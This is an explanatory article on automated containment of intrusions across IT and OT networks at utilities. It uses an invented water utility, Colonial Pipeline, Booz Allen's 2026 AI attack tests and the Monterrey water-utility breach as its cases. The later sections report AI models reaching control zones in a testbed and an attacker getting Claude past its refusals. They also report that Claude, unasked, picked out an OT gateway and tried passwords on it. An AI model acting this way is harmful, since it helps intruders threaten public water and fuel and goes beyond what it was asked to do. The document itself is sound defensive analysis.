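# Autonomous cybersecurity response across IT and OT: correlating signals and executing pre-authorised containment

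## IT, OT, containment and pre-authorisation

Autonomous cybersecurity response uses software to detect an intruder in a computer network and act against them without waiting for a person to approve each step. An antivirus program that quarantines a file is a simple example. The task is harder in organisations that run physical equipment, such as water companies, power grids, refineries and railways, because they depend on two kinds of computer systems. Information technology (IT) handles data and business processes such as email, billing and payroll, while operational technology (OT) monitors or controls the physical equipment. An intruder can enter through IT and do the worst damage in OT, so the software has to combine observations from both into one account of a possible attack, a step called correlation. The next step, containment, stops the intruder from spreading or doing more harm,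 and comes before removal. A pre-authorised containment action is one that accountable people have approved in advance for stated conditions.

The trouble is that containment mostly works by cutting things off, and in OT some of those things keep the water running.

### A small water utility

An invented water utility, whose figures are all illustrative, supplies a town of 20,000 people. Thirty office computers handle bills, email and maintenance schedules. In the control room next door, two operator displays show tank levels, pump states and alarms. The displays get their data from a SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) server. Operators use SCADA systems to watch and command equipment, often at many sites. In the town, three pumping stations and a hilltop tank each have a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that reads sensors and drives pumps, valves, motors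 or breakers.

The PLC at the main pumping station starts a pump when the tank level falls to 3 metres and stops it at 4.5 metres. An operator can change both settings from a display. The SCADA server collects readings from every PLC every five seconds, an interval that NIST, the US standards institute, uses as an example in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023). The PLC can run the pump without the server because it compares the tank level with the settings in its own memory, many times in each five-second interval.

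Engineers usually sort such a system by the Purdue levels, a layered description that runs from field devices at level 0 to business networks at levels 4 and 5. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies still treat it as the accepted framework in CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). For the water utility it comes out like this:

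| Purdue level | What sits there | At the utility |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Office computers, billing, email |
| Between 4 and 3 | Buffer network | Remote-access server, a copy of the operating records |
| 3 | Site-wide supervision | The historian, a database of past readings |
| 2 | Local supervision | SCADA server, operator displays |
| 1 | Local controllers | PLCs |
| 0 | Field devices | Pumps, valves, level sensors |

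The buffer network, often called a DMZ (demilitarised zone), is meant to stop office computers from connecting directly to the control room. NIST advises firewall rules that permit traffic only between adjacent levels, so a level 4 machine should have no direct path to level 2, 1 or 0. A stricter alternative is a hardware gateway that passes data in only one direction.

Early OT ran on isolated networks with proprietary protocols, and few organisations connected it to IT. That changed when ordinary networking equipment became cheap and organisations wanted the data. The utility's managers want yesterday's pumped volumes in a spreadsheet, the on-call engineer wants to check an alarm from home at night, and the pump vendor wants to diagnose faults remotely. These are all good reasons to connect the two, but each connection also gives intruders a path. In *OT and ICS Incident Response in the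 Era of Living-off-the-Land Attacks*, Dean Parsons describes intruders who move from IT into OT with valid passwords and trusted remote access, then use the plant's own engineering software, so there may be no malicious program for antivirus software to find.

### The laptop and the operator's display

Suppose a billing clerk opens a malicious attachment and the laptop raises an alarm. Someone isolates the laptop from the network, and the IT contractor wipes the disk and reinstalls the system. The clerk loses an afternoon, and nobody in the town notices. The same is true if the alarm was a false positive, triggered by harmless activity.

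If the same alarm occurs on the SCADA server, isolating that server will freeze or blank the operators' displays. The PLCs will keep running on the last values they received, so the tank will keep filling and emptying, and there may be no problem for an hour or two. But the operators will no longer receive alarms or be able to change set points. If a main bursts during that time, they will find out only when someone phones them.

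Niedermaier (2026), in *OT Containment Strategies*, turns this into a rule: isolate the supervisory computers but keep the path from controller to equipment, because a PLC can often operate without its display. These are learning notes, which Niedermaier marks as made with AI assistance, so they carry little authority by themselves, but the rule is sensible engineering. "Often" is an important qualification, though. Suppose the pump's PLC gets the tank level by radio from the PLC on the hill, four kilometres away. Isolating either PLC cuts off the reading. What happens next depends on how a programmer, perhaps fifteen years ago, chose to handle a missing value. The pump may stop and let the tank drain, or it may keep running on the last good reading until the tank overflows. Only somebody who has looked at that station's program can tell which will happen, and it is better to check before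 an incident.

NIST describes the same failure on a grid. A fault in the microwave network that carries a power company's SCADA traffic could leave a large generating unit without monitoring or control. The unit would go offline, and the resulting imbalance could spread into a wide blackout. The example involves no attacker, only a loss of communication, which network isolation also causes.

Switching off or restarting a controller is even worse. A restart is an ordinary remedy in IT, but NIST considers it usually unacceptable in OT, where operators often plan outages days or weeks ahead and cannot always stop a process without losing production. Niedermaier warns against restarting a PLC, even one that an intruder may have reprogrammed, before someone has assessed the effect on the process, because the PLC's current logic may still be keeping the process in a safe condition.

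Parsons concludes that containment need not mean shutdown. He argues that controlled operation may be safer than aggressive isolation when responders understand the threat, have constrained it and see no effect on the physical process. This engineering argument does not depend on his further claim that responders must be trained in this kind of response, which deserves less weight because he writes for SANS, a company that sells such training.

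### What the tools record, and what they can do

A SIEM (security information and event management) platform collects logs from firewalls, servers and applications and compares them with rules and a baseline of ordinary activity to produce alerts. Its weakness is incomplete coverage. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) gives the example of an organisation that forwards logs from ten of its twelve directory servers, and so has a blind spot for activity on the other two. Making records comparable is also tedious, because products name the same field differently, such as "src_ip" and "sourceAddress". Clocks that are unsynchronised or set to different time zones can scramble the order of events. A login may then appear to follow the command it made possible, which prevents the SIEM from correlating them correctly.

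Endpoint detection and response (EDR) is software that records activity on an individual computer and can block programs or disconnect the computer from the network. Microsoft's *Take response actions on a device* lists actions that include running an antivirus scan, restricting which programs may run, and isolating the device. EDR suits office computers and may suit the SCADA server, but it rarely suits a PLC, which often lacks the memory and processing power for extra software. NIST recommends installing monitoring software on operator displays, SCADA servers and engineering workstations only where it does not harm performance or safety. It also reports that antivirus scans and updates can load the processor enough to disturb time-critical control.

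The rest of OT can be covered by passive network monitoring. A sensor receives a copy of the traffic from a tap or from a mirror port on a switch, and analyses it without sending anything to the controllers. This works well because OT traffic is repetitive. At the water utility, the same server sends the same requests to the same four PLCs all day, so a new machine that sends a programming command stands out at once. However, a passive sensor cannot stop the command. It may also be unable to analyse encrypted traffic, and NIST notes that a mirror port can slow the network.

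Orchestration software, usually called SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response), connects these tools and acts through them. It runs playbooks, which are written sequences of response steps with conditions. Playbooks can be written for people or for machines, and a standard machine-readable format exists. When a specified event occurs, the software might quarantine a computer through the EDR product, block traffic at a firewall, or revoke a password. The SOAR platform therefore needs no sensor of its own, and it can act through whatever its owner has connected to it. If that includes the firewall in the buffer network, a mistaken rule about office laptops can interrupt the control room.

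The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that a badly configured SOAR platform may mistake normal behaviour for an incident, isolate the source and disrupt the service. It considers SOAR usually unsuitable for organisations without an established SIEM and an experienced security team, and rates good log analysis a better investment than automated response. A small water utility is a good example of an organisation that should wait to adopt SOAR, or limit automatic action to a few simple cases.

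### The range of containment actions

Between "do nothing" and "turn off the water" lie a good many choices. Applied to the invented utility:

| Action | What it stops | What it may interrupt | The way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block one connection at a firewall | Traffic between two named machines, or one service such as remote desktop | Legitimate work on the same path, such as a vendor's diagnosis of a pump | Delete the rule |
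| Disable one account and end its sessions | An intruder who uses that stolen password | The account's real owner, and any automatic task that logs in with it | Re-enable the account with a new password |
| Isolate an office computer | Spread from that machine, and theft of data through it | One person's work | Release it from the EDR console; reinstall first if the infection was real |
| Isolate the SCADA server or an operator display | Hostile commands to PLCs from that machine | The operators' view, alarms and remote control | Start a backup display; check the PLC programs and set points before release |
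| Isolate a segment, such as one pumping station | Movement into or out of the station | Remote readings, and any control loop that needs data from another site | Reopen the switch port or firewall zone, possibly on site |
| Cut the whole IT/OT boundary | Movement from the office into OT, and remote control through the office | Remote support, records for the office, any plant task that relies on an office system | Reconnect after checks on both sides |
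| Controlled shutdown | Harm that the equipment could do under hostile commands | The water supply | Restart in sequence, refill and flush the mains, test the water |

Niedermaier arranges containment by how much of the network it covers, from a single host up to full isolation of OT. That ordering helps in judging how far an intruder might still travel, but it is a bad guide to the harm containment would do. At this utility, the pumps, the PLCs and the control room would all keep working if the whole IT/OT boundary were cut, and the office would lose its spreadsheet. Isolating just one host would leave the operators unable to see the process if that host were the SCADA server. Whoever writes the permissions therefore has to rank actions at each site by what would stop working.

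That favourable result for the boundary also depends on which IT services the plant uses. NIST warns that OT may rely on IT for business applications, so an incident confined to IT can still lead to an OT disconnect or shutdown. If the operators' passwords are stored on an office server, cutting the boundary may lock them out of their displays at the next login. An isolation point, a place in the network prepared in advance where a connection can be cut, is of little use until someone has cut the connection on a quiet day and recorded what stopped working. An isolation plan is the last of the eight principles in the British NCSC's *Secure Connectivity Principles for Operational Technology (OT)*.

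Releasing an isolated computer needs as much scrutiny as isolating it, because the release can fail. According to Microsoft's *Explain device actions*, an isolated computer loses the network but keeps its link to the Defender security service, and Microsoft provides a button to release it at any time. Red Canary's support page *Defender for Endpoint Agent Stuck in Isolation* covers computers that have lost contact with the console that should release them, for instance because they reach the internet through an automatically configured proxy or a full VPN tunnel. Someone then has to take a script to the machine and run it there as an administrator. This is easy in an office, but NIST points out that OT components are often remote and not continually staffed. At a pumping station, someone may have to drive out at night, and the state of the pump would be unknown until they arrive.

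### The parts of a pre-authorisation

A permission given beforehand has to settle everything that a person would otherwise weigh at the moment of the alarm. That comes to six parts: the trigger, the action, its scope, its duration, the way back, and the person accountable. The water utility might write one as follows (again, illustrative):

- Trigger: the EDR software on the remote-access server reports password theft, and within fifteen minutes the passive OT sensor reports a new connection from that server to a PLC.
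- Action: block traffic from the remote-access server into OT, and disable the vendor account that was logged in.
- Scope: that server and that account. The permission never extends to the SCADA server, the displays or a PLC.
- Duration: four hours, with a call to the duty engineer at once and another after three hours.
- Way back: the control-room operator removes the block from a console that does not depend on the blocked path. Staff rehearse this every quarter.
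- Person accountable: the operations manager, who signs the permission after review by the control engineer and the security contractor.

Microsoft's description of automatic isolation in Defender covers most of these parts. The trigger is a high-confidence finding that a device is compromised. The action blocks the device's external connections, except those to required security services and those the customer has excluded. The scope is the affected device, which for now must be a workstation. The isolation has a time limit and can be released manually. The customer still has to name the accountable person and decide which machines the software may isolate.

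The most difficult part of pre-authorised containment is defining the trigger. Suppose a single detection rule checks 1,000 events a day and wrongly flags one in a thousand. If every flag triggers containment, that produces about 365 false containments a year, against perhaps one real intrusion. If containment also requires a second signal from a different tool, and that signal is present by chance in 1% of the false cases, the false containments fall to about four a year. These numbers are invented, but whenever real attacks are rare, even an accurate rule fires mostly at harmless activity. The calculation also assumes that the two signals' errors are independent, which they may not be. A contractor who updates a PLC on a Sunday from a new laptop can set off both at once, so the trigger should also take the maintenance calendar into account.

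A time limit on a block reduces the harm from a mistake, since the block lapses even if nobody attends to it, but it also reopens the path to an intruder who waits. This is why the duty engineer, who can renew the block, gets a second call. A utility might reasonably choose a long limit, or none, for an office laptop, and a short limit with someone on the way for anything that touches the process.

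On who should approve pre-authorised actions, the Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends that security staff identify which parts of a response to automate and that legal or risk experts examine the consequences. NIST recommends that control engineers and system operators work closely with IT security staff. At a small utility, this may mean a phone call between three people. Niedermaier's advice to record who authorised and who executed each action is more important when software executes it, because otherwise the log will not name anyone.

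Pre-authorisation also moves the human from being in the loop, where a person must approve an action before it happens, to being on the loop, where the system acts while a person watches and can stop it. The water utility's permission puts the duty engineer on the loop, because the block is already in place when the telephone rings. CISA and its partners favour keeping a human in the loop for critical OT decisions, and they warn that problems with AI that directly influences control can escalate before operators become aware of them. If an action finishes before a person can stop it, supervision on the loop is a weak safeguard unless the action is easy to undo. Blocking a connection is therefore much better suited to this kind of supervision than stopping a pump.

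### Fixed automation, response agents and safety systems

The permission above describes fixed automation. If the two signals arrive, the software takes the two listed actions, and an engineer can read the rule beforehand and test every branch. A response agent is software that reads security observations, chooses a response and can carry it out. Given the same alarm, it might disable the account, block the server, isolate the server, or wait for more evidence. This flexibility is useful because intruders do not keep to the cases that somebody wrote down. But the accountable person now approves a set of possible actions and a method of choosing among them, without knowing in advance which action the agent will take. The most important part of the permission is therefore its scope, meaning a list of the actions the agent can take and a technical barrier that blocks all others. If the agent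 uses a language model, the same input may also produce different outputs, because developers usually build randomness into such models, as CISA and its partners mention in their definitions. One successful test is therefore weak evidence that the agent will respond the same way again.

The label "AI" does not mark this boundary reliably, because the same agencies count ladder logic, the rule-based programming common in PLCs, among AI systems that do not learn. The useful test for pre-authorisation is whether a person can list in advance which action follows each observation.

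CISA and its partners give autonomous defence of both IT and OT as an example of what runs at levels 4 and 5, among the business systems. If an agent at those levels cuts the link between IT and OT, it also loses its own connection to OT. It then can't see the sensor data that would show whether the containment worked, and it may be unable to reverse it. Someone on the OT side therefore needs the authority and equipment to complete the response.

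A safety instrumented system also acts without waiting for human approval, but it is a separate control system that brings a process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a set limit. NIST describes it as a combination of sensors, a logic solver and final elements such as valves, and says it is typically used in chemical, refinery and nuclear processes. The invented utility might have something simpler, perhaps only a float switch that cuts power to the pump before the tank overflows. The switch responds to the water level, so it works the same way whether the cause is a failed sensor, a tired operator's mistake or an intruder.

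The safety system's simplicity also limits it. It does not respond to an intruder who lets the tank run low without crossing a trip limit, and a trip leaves the intruder in the network. A response agent may identify the intruder correctly but have no information about what the pump is doing. The two therefore complement each other, provided that containment never interferes with the safety system. Traditional designs keep the safety system physically separate from ordinary control, but NIST notes that in some modern designs the two communicate or share equipment. In those designs, a broad network isolation could unintentionally affect the safety system. For such cases, NIST states, "Any security measure that impairs safety is unacceptable."

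## How long defenders have: Colonial Pipeline in 2021 and the Booz Allen tests in 2026

In May 2021 the operators of Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half the fuel that the US East Coast consumes, stopped the whole system because of an intrusion into the company's office computers. They already had permission to do this, and no software took part in the decision. Five years later, in tests by the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton, AI models got from the edge of a laboratory network into its industrial control zone in about 15 minutes. If attackers can do the same, a person who must approve each containment action may be too slow. The times from the two cases support this for some actions but not for others.

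### The morning of 7 May 2021

The attackers, a criminal group called DarkSide, used ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that the criminals can demand money for the key. They were in the network for eight days before anyone noticed. In testimony reported by Utility Dive, Charles Carmakal of the forensic firm Mandiant dated the earliest evidence to 29 April, when the intruder logged in to a remote-access appliance with an employee's username and password. The login used an old access profile that the company had not meant to keep in use and that required only a password.

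Joseph Blount, Colonial's chief executive at the time, described the morning of the shutdown to a House committee in *Testimony of Joseph Blount* (2021). Just before 5:00 an employee found the ransom note on an IT network system and told the operations supervisor in the control centre. The supervisor issued a stop-work order, and employees began the shutdown at about 5:55. By 6:10 they had confirmed that all 5,500 miles of pipeline, with some 260 delivery points in 13 states and Washington, D.C., were shut down.

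The shutdown therefore took fifteen minutes. Some of the hour before it may have been spent deciding and some preparing to stop a very long pipeline full of fuel, but Blount gives no time for the order.

The supervisor could give the order because everyone at Colonial, from the chief executive to field operators, may halt operations if they believe the safety of the company's systems is at risk. The company calls this pre-authorisation "stop-work authority". It is an old practice that comes from physical safety. In the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Threats to Critical Infrastructure* (2022), Blount told senators that the same training covers an extension cord someone might trip over.

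Stop-work authority is much looser than the invented water utility's permission. It requires only a belief and, as Blount describes it, has no limit on scope or duration. That is right for a worker who smells petrol beside a pump, because a false alarm only idles the pump. On 7 May the same authority covered shutting down a pipeline that supplied fuel to a dozen states because of a ransom note on an office computer.

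Authority granted in advance saved time at Colonial. Staff already had the authority to stop the pipeline and did so in little more than an hour. The company's response plan contained nothing about paying a ransom, so that decision went to the chief executive, who consulted Mandiant and lawyers. The company decided that evening to negotiate and paid $4.4 million the next day.

### What the control room knew about OT

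Blount said the shutdown was meant to keep the malware out of OT, if it had not already got there. At five in the morning, nobody at Colonial knew where the attack had started or how far it had spread. When Senator James Lankford asked whether the intruders could have changed pressure or flow, Blount answered that the company had not known that day, and probably not for days afterwards. Colonial had not ruled out a physical attack either, so staff drove more than 29,000 miles to inspect the 5,500-mile system. A month later, Mandiant had found no evidence that DarkSide had entered OT.

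Senator Josh Hawley put it to Blount that Colonial had shut down OT purely as a precaution. Blount replied that even a one percent chance of compromise would have made the shutdown worthwhile. He was defending a decision already made, and the figure is not an estimate, but it is useful to see what it implies. Let *p* be the chance that the intruder is in OT, *H* the harm if the line keeps running with the intruder there, and *C* the cost of stopping. Stopping is worthwhile if

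*p* × *H* > *C*

If *p* is 1%, *H* must be more than a hundred times *C*. A ruptured fuel line near a town might well meet that condition, so the supervisor's decision was reasonable for someone who had a ransom note and could not see into the OT systems.

It would be a terrible rule for a machine. After an ordinary password theft in the office, software with no observations from OT can rarely show that the chance of an OT compromise is below 1%, so it would stop the pipeline each time. If the chance really were 1%, it would stop the pipeline a hundred times for every intruder who had reached OT. Faster approval would not help. Colonial lacked evidence that could quickly raise or lower *p*, such as a passive sensor's record of every new connection into the control network over the previous week.

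A narrower containment action might have been to cut the connection between IT and OT and keep pumping. Blount describes no such prepared option, and it might not have worked for long. He told the Senate committee that Colonial spent the first week working to restore the IT systems it needed to run the pipeline safely, which his operations team judged quicker than running the whole system by hand. Staff did operate some local lines manually within hours, but only because the company still had a few employees who remembered how. Many of that generation had retired. NIST warns about operations depending on IT in this way.

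Colonial chose that morning to keep the stopped line under pressure, with people in the field reading gauges, so that it could restart sooner.

### What the stoppage cost

Colonial began returning its lines to service on the evening of 12 May, five and a half days after the shutdown. It announced normal operations on 15 May, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Average US retail gasoline price exceeds $3/gal for first time* (2021). Deliveries took longer to recover because fuel moves through the pipe at about five miles an hour and needs more than eight days to travel a thousand miles. Blount knew of only one earlier shutdown of the whole system, which lasted a couple of hours at the turn of the year 2000.

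Hawley said nearly 16,000 filling stations were without fuel. S&P Global (2021) reported that around half or more of the stations in several south-eastern states had run out because of regional shortages and panic buying. Blount recalled people filling rubbish bags with petrol and fighting in queues.

The shutdown raised petrol prices much less than the headlines suggested. The University of Kansas' *Cyberattack on Colonial Pipeline affected gas prices far less than initially reported* (2021) describes a study by Tsvetanov and Slaria, who used daily prices by city to compare price changes in affected areas with those elsewhere. This comparison excludes price rises that happened everywhere at once. They found an increase of about 4 cents a gallon in the affected areas, and drivers felt most of it after the pipeline had reopened. But price data don't capture the harm to drivers who couldn't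 buy petrol at all. The shortage did more harm than the price increase, and it came from the containment as much as from the ransomware.

### The Booz Allen tests

Booz Allen published the results of its OT tests on 6 October 2026. The fullest English account is Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set*. Booz Allen ran the tests in an isolated laboratory in Chantilly, Virginia, equipped to resemble a factory. The testbed contained hundreds of IT and OT devices, including real controllers, a SCADA platform, a motor drive, sensors and a robotic arm, arranged in layered zones like those of a working plant.

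The operators gave the models subnet boundaries and general directions, but no source code, engineering documents or guidance on OT. The models had to flag risks to safety-critical equipment and stop for human approval before anything physical happened. The Greek outlet Infocom reports that the models also needed approval before exploiting any vulnerability.

The models achieved all eight objectives Booz Allen set. In one run, they began acting in the control zone just over 16 minutes after breaking through the network's outer defences, and in the last test they took control of the robotic arm and moved it. According to Help Net Security, they mostly relied on default passwords and the equipment's own protocols, as a skilled engineer could. But one run combined work that had previously needed several specialists and days of effort.

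Firewalls, segmentation and endpoint software blocked or delayed some of the models' steps and flagged unusual activity. One controller at first rejected a command to stop, and in one run a local setting prevented a remote start of the motor. In many cases the models then found another route. The local setting, like the float switch at the invented utility, works without anyone having to recognise an intruder.

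A single SCADA gateway had live connections to fourteen OT devices, including every PLC the models had identified. If an intruder takes over such a gateway, cutting it off protects more equipment than any other single cut, but it may also leave the operators unable to see the process. The models also altered what the operators' displays showed. A person on the loop who watches only those displays may therefore see a normal process and cancel a correct containment action. The remedy is an independent reading, from a gauge or from someone at the site.

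### The times side by side

Containment works only if it finishes before the harm does. If *T* is the time from the intruder's entry to the harm, defenders need

detection + investigation + approval + execution < *T*

Pre-authorisation removes most of the approval time and, if software applies the trigger, most of the investigation time. Software also executes network actions faster, but none of this shortens detection.

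| Stage | Colonial, 2021 | Booz Allen tests, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Eight days after the first known login | Some tools flagged activity; no times reported |
| Investigation and approval | About an hour, including any preparation | No times reported |
| Execution | 15 minutes to stop the pipeline | No times reported |
| Finding out whether the intruder was in OT | Days | Not applicable |
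| Intruder's passage from perimeter to control zone | No evidence that it happened | Just over 16 minutes in one run |

Colonial stopped the pipeline about 70 minutes after finding the ransom note. An instant response would have shortened the time from the attackers' first login to containment by less than 1%. As far as Mandiant could tell, it would not have kept DarkSide out of any system. It would also have stopped the fuel an hour earlier.

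Against an intruder as fast as the models in that one run, the 70 minutes would have been far too long. The fifteen minutes of shutdown alone would have used up nearly all the time available. A controlled shutdown of a large process is therefore a poor response to a fast intruder, whoever approves it. A firewall block takes seconds, so the outcome can depend on how long approval takes.

At the invented water utility, an intruder breaks into the remote-access server at 2:00 and can reach the first PLC 16 minutes later, at 2:16. The EDR software raises an alarm at 2:05. Apart from the 16 minutes, these times are illustrative.

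- If an analyst has to phone the duty engineer, who wakes up, logs in and reads the alarm, the block is in place at about 2:21, five minutes late.
- If an operator is awake in the control room with a written instruction and a button, it is in place by 2:09.
- If the software acts by itself, it is in place by 2:06.
- If the alarm comes only at 2:15, the software and the intruder finish together.

Finding the approver is the slow part in this example. A utility can wait for a person to approve this action if its control room is staffed, but probably not if its engineer is asleep at home.

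The example also shows a flaw in the permission the utility wrote earlier, which requires two signals before the block. The second signal is a new connection from the remote-access server to a PLC, so a fast intruder has already reached the PLC when it appears, at 2:16. Correlating signals reduces false positives, but waiting for each additional signal delays the response. The utility could keep the two-signal condition for the block and let the first signal alone trigger a less disruptive action, such as suspending the vendor account for an hour, since a mistaken suspension would only require the vendor to make a phone call.

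### How far to trust the sixteen minutes

The 16-minute figure comes from one run, and neither Help Net Security nor Infocom reports how much the time varied between runs, so defenders can't tell whether it was typical or unusually fast. The two outlets also don't report whether the 16 minutes include the time the models spent waiting for approval. If they do, people on the attacking side reviewed and approved steps within that time, which suggests that approval can be quick when the approver is present and expects the request. If they don't, 16 minutes is the time for an attacker who doesn't need approval.

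Neither account mentions human defenders. The security tools were running, but nobody seems to have been reading their alerts, disabling accounts or cutting connections. The tests therefore show how fast the models could cross a network protected only by its built-in defences, but not how often a competent team would have failed to stop them in time. An attentive team might have stopped the models at the first flagged step, or there might have been too few alerts to act on. Infocom reports that the agents became less visible when they used the equipment's ordinary protocols and trusted connections, so detection is at least as much of a worry as approval.

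Booz Allen calls its factory testbed results preliminary and says that the consequences elsewhere would depend on the architecture, the equipment, the engineered safeguards and the attacker's access. Default passwords are common in OT, so the testbed was not unrealistically easy, but a plant that has removed them should still expect a slower intruder. Earlier Booz Allen tests of general hacking ability support this. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports that nearly every model did well against a flaw that the testers had planted, while all nine frontier models tried on a real, unseen flaw in a large production library scored zero.

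Outsiders will find the OT result hard to repeat because Booz Allen has not named the models it tested. Infocom, citing The Register, reports that it used two models from leading providers. The firm does name models in its *Cyber Weapon Index* (2026), which ranks thirty of them. But a plant owner cannot learn from the OT tests whether a particular model poses this risk, or whether a newer one is faster.

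A short time to compromise also helps Booz Allen sell its security products and services and argue for new rules. In September 2026 the firm launched Guile, a product that lures attackers' AI towards decoys and can trigger containment through a customer's existing endpoint and firewall controls. ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen: Frontier AI Model Can Run Full Intrusion Unaided* reports the launch and the firm's claim, based on its own testing, that its countermeasures cut autonomous attackers' success by more than 95%. The firm also wants enforceable deadlines for infrastructure operators to show they are ready for AI-enabled attacks. Its page *Cyber-Physical Defense Operations* advertises OT security services that draw on the Chantilly laboratory.

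Booz Allen's commercial interest is a good reason to want the same measurement from someone with nothing to sell. That interest doesn't make the 16-minute figure wrong, and Booz Allen also reported the defences that worked, which a pure sales document would have left out.

The closest evidence so far comes from the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* reports that the laboratory's researchers used the AI model Claude to emulate attacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant much faster than they could have otherwise. Anthropic makes Claude, so it too has an interest in the result. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (2026) itself describes an AI agent that reconstructs complex attacks for defenders in minutes instead of weeks. Both results support the claim that AI shortens an attacker's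 preparation, but neither tested an attacker's speed against a plant's defenders.

### Intruders who wait

Many intruders move slowly. DarkSide spent eight days in Colonial's network, and others stay for much longer. In *Critical Infrastructure Under Attack*, an article in Booz Allen's own magazine, Capra, Forbes and colleagues (2026) warn of threats "already lurking within OT systems". When an intruder has been inside for months, an hour's wait for approval adds little to the delay, and money is probably better spent on detection than on faster response.

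An intruder can also avoid automatic containment by waiting. The water utility's permission applies only if the second signal comes within fifteen minutes of the first, so it doesn't cover someone who steals the vendor's password on Monday and uses it on Thursday.

A longer window would fix this, but it would also let in more coincidences. Suppose the 1% chance of a matching second signal, from the earlier illustrative calculation, applied to a fifteen-minute window. Eight days contain 768 such windows. If chance signals arrive independently and at a steady rate, the probability of at least one match in eight days is 1 − 0.99^768, or more than 99.9%. Nearly every false alarm would be matched by a second signal, so requiring one would prevent almost no false containments. Long windows are therefore better suited to alerts that a person investigates in the morning. Automatic blocks need short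 windows, or second signals so specific that they almost never occur by chance.

Still, an intruder who has spent months learning how a plant works may need only minutes to go from the first hostile command to causing damage. If a sensor detects that command, a prepared block on one connection may be the only containment quick enough.

So the claim that approval is now too slow holds for a fairly small group of network actions that take seconds, are easy to reverse, and would otherwise wait while someone finds the approver. It does not hold for shutting down a process, which is slow to execute and costly to get wrong. This reading fits Booz Allen's advice, reported by ExecutiveBiz, that leaders should define clear authority for automated actions and agree beforehand on which operational risks they will accept.

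### The 2026 attacks on utilities

Real attackers have already caused physical effects this year. Help Net Security reports that over about six months they disrupted water and wastewater utilities in at least seven US states, causing flooding and loss of pressure, and knocked a gas-turbine plant in the United Kingdom offline for four days. Nobody has publicly attributed any of these attacks to AI. Help Net Security suggests that AI models could help attackers achieve such effects faster, which is a plausible forecast. It doesn't report how long the attackers took to cause damage after gaining entry, so these attacks cannot confirm or refute the 16-minute figure. Investigators did find that an attacker used commercial AI in the intrusion at a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, but they found no evidence that the attacker reached the control systems.

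## Correlating IT and OT signals: the intrusion at a Monterrey water utility

The attacker in Monterrey broke into the utility's office network in January 2026 and seems to have had no interest in its pumps. An AI model, asked to survey that network, identified a server that led towards OT, and automated attempts to log in to it followed. On an IT security screen, a run of failed logins at one server looks like a minor event. The software can recognise it as serious only if correlation supplies the information that the server leads towards OT.

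### The campaign and the gateway

Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, discovered the wider campaign. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) reports that Gambit's researchers were trying new ways to observe attackers online when they found publicly accessible material from recent attacks, including long conversations with Claude. From December 2025 the attacker had used Claude against Mexican government bodies, including the federal tax authority, and had taken 150 gigabytes of data. Claude refused some requests, but the attacker got round this, and the model ran thousands of commands on government networks. Gambit attributes most of the technical work to AI. According to Cybersecurity Dive (2026), it also found several victims that the attackers had compromised manually.

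The main public account of the intrusion at the water utility is Dragos' *AI in the Breach*. Dragos, which sells OT monitoring and incident response, examined this one intrusion at Gambit's request. Its analysts went through more than 350 files, most of them AI-written attack scripts.

After the break-in, the attacker told Claude to gather information about the internal IT network. Claude found an industrial gateway, a server that passes data between OT systems and the office and has a web page for monitoring and control. Although the attacker had not asked about OT, Claude rated the gateway a valuable target and noted that a single password protected its web page. It then read the vendor's documentation, compiled likely passwords and ran two rounds of automated login attempts. Both rounds failed, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility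 Intrusion*, and the attacker went back to stealing data from other systems. Dragos' analysts found no sign that the attacker had reached a control system or could see any of the industrial environment, SecurityWeek reports.

Dragos says the gateway was identified "within hours" of IT access and that manual work would take considerably longer, but it gives no measured comparison. The figure is also not comparable to Booz Allen's 16 minutes, which ended with models acting inside a control zone, while the Monterrey figure ends at a login page. Still, a few hours is enough time for a person to read an alert and make a phone call, if a tool raises the alert.

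The evidence shows only that an attacker without specialised OT knowledge found an entry point to OT. It is not known whether the same attacker, with Claude's help, could have done anything useful beyond that point. Commentators have drawn broader conclusions, including Ari Ben Am of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, who told Cybersecurity Dive that attackers no longer need specialised OT knowledge. Dragos was more careful, writing in May 2026 that it had not seen autonomous AI attacks on OT outside the laboratory and that the models brought no new OT techniques.

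It also concluded that prevention alone is becoming insufficient and that utilities need OT detection, which it sells. In Monterrey, the gateway's password kept the intruder out. The advice may still be sound, since the next gateway may have its default password, but the case supports changing passwords at least as strongly as buying sensors.

### Evidence from the attacker's side

Nearly everything known about the intrusion comes from scripts and conversations that the attacker left behind. These show what the attacker tried, but much less about what the utility's firewalls and servers recorded or whether anyone checked those records. The lack of evidence that the attacker reached OT is also less reassuring, because an attacker who did so by hand might have left no trace of it in a collection of AI-written scripts.

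Other details are unsettled. Gambit counted nine government agencies, while Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* gives eleven organisations plus the utility. Claims Journal describes one unknown user, but Live Science describes a small group. Mexico's electoral institute said it had found no breach, the state of Jalisco denied one, and the Monterrey utility did not immediately comment. Gambit had a reason to want attention, since it published its first findings on the day it announced $61 million in funding.

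Anthropic investigated and disrupted the attacker's activity and banned the accounts. OpenAI first said that its tools had refused the attacker's requests. It later told Infosecurity Magazine that someone had used its GPT-4.1 model to analyse and summarise content from the compromised systems (*OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos*). These statements make the misuse of the models fairly certain, but they don't confirm each breach.

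For the purpose of correlation, then, the case supplies the attacker's actions but not the defender's records. The right-hand column below is hypothetical throughout.

| Event | In Dragos' account? | What a defender's tools might record (hypothetical) |
|---|---|---|
| Compromise of the office network | Yes | An EDR alert on one computer |
| Survey of the internal network | Yes | Short connections from one machine to many others |
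| Password guesses at the gateway | Yes | Failed logins in the gateway's own log |
| Theft of data from IT systems | Yes | Large outbound transfers at a firewall |
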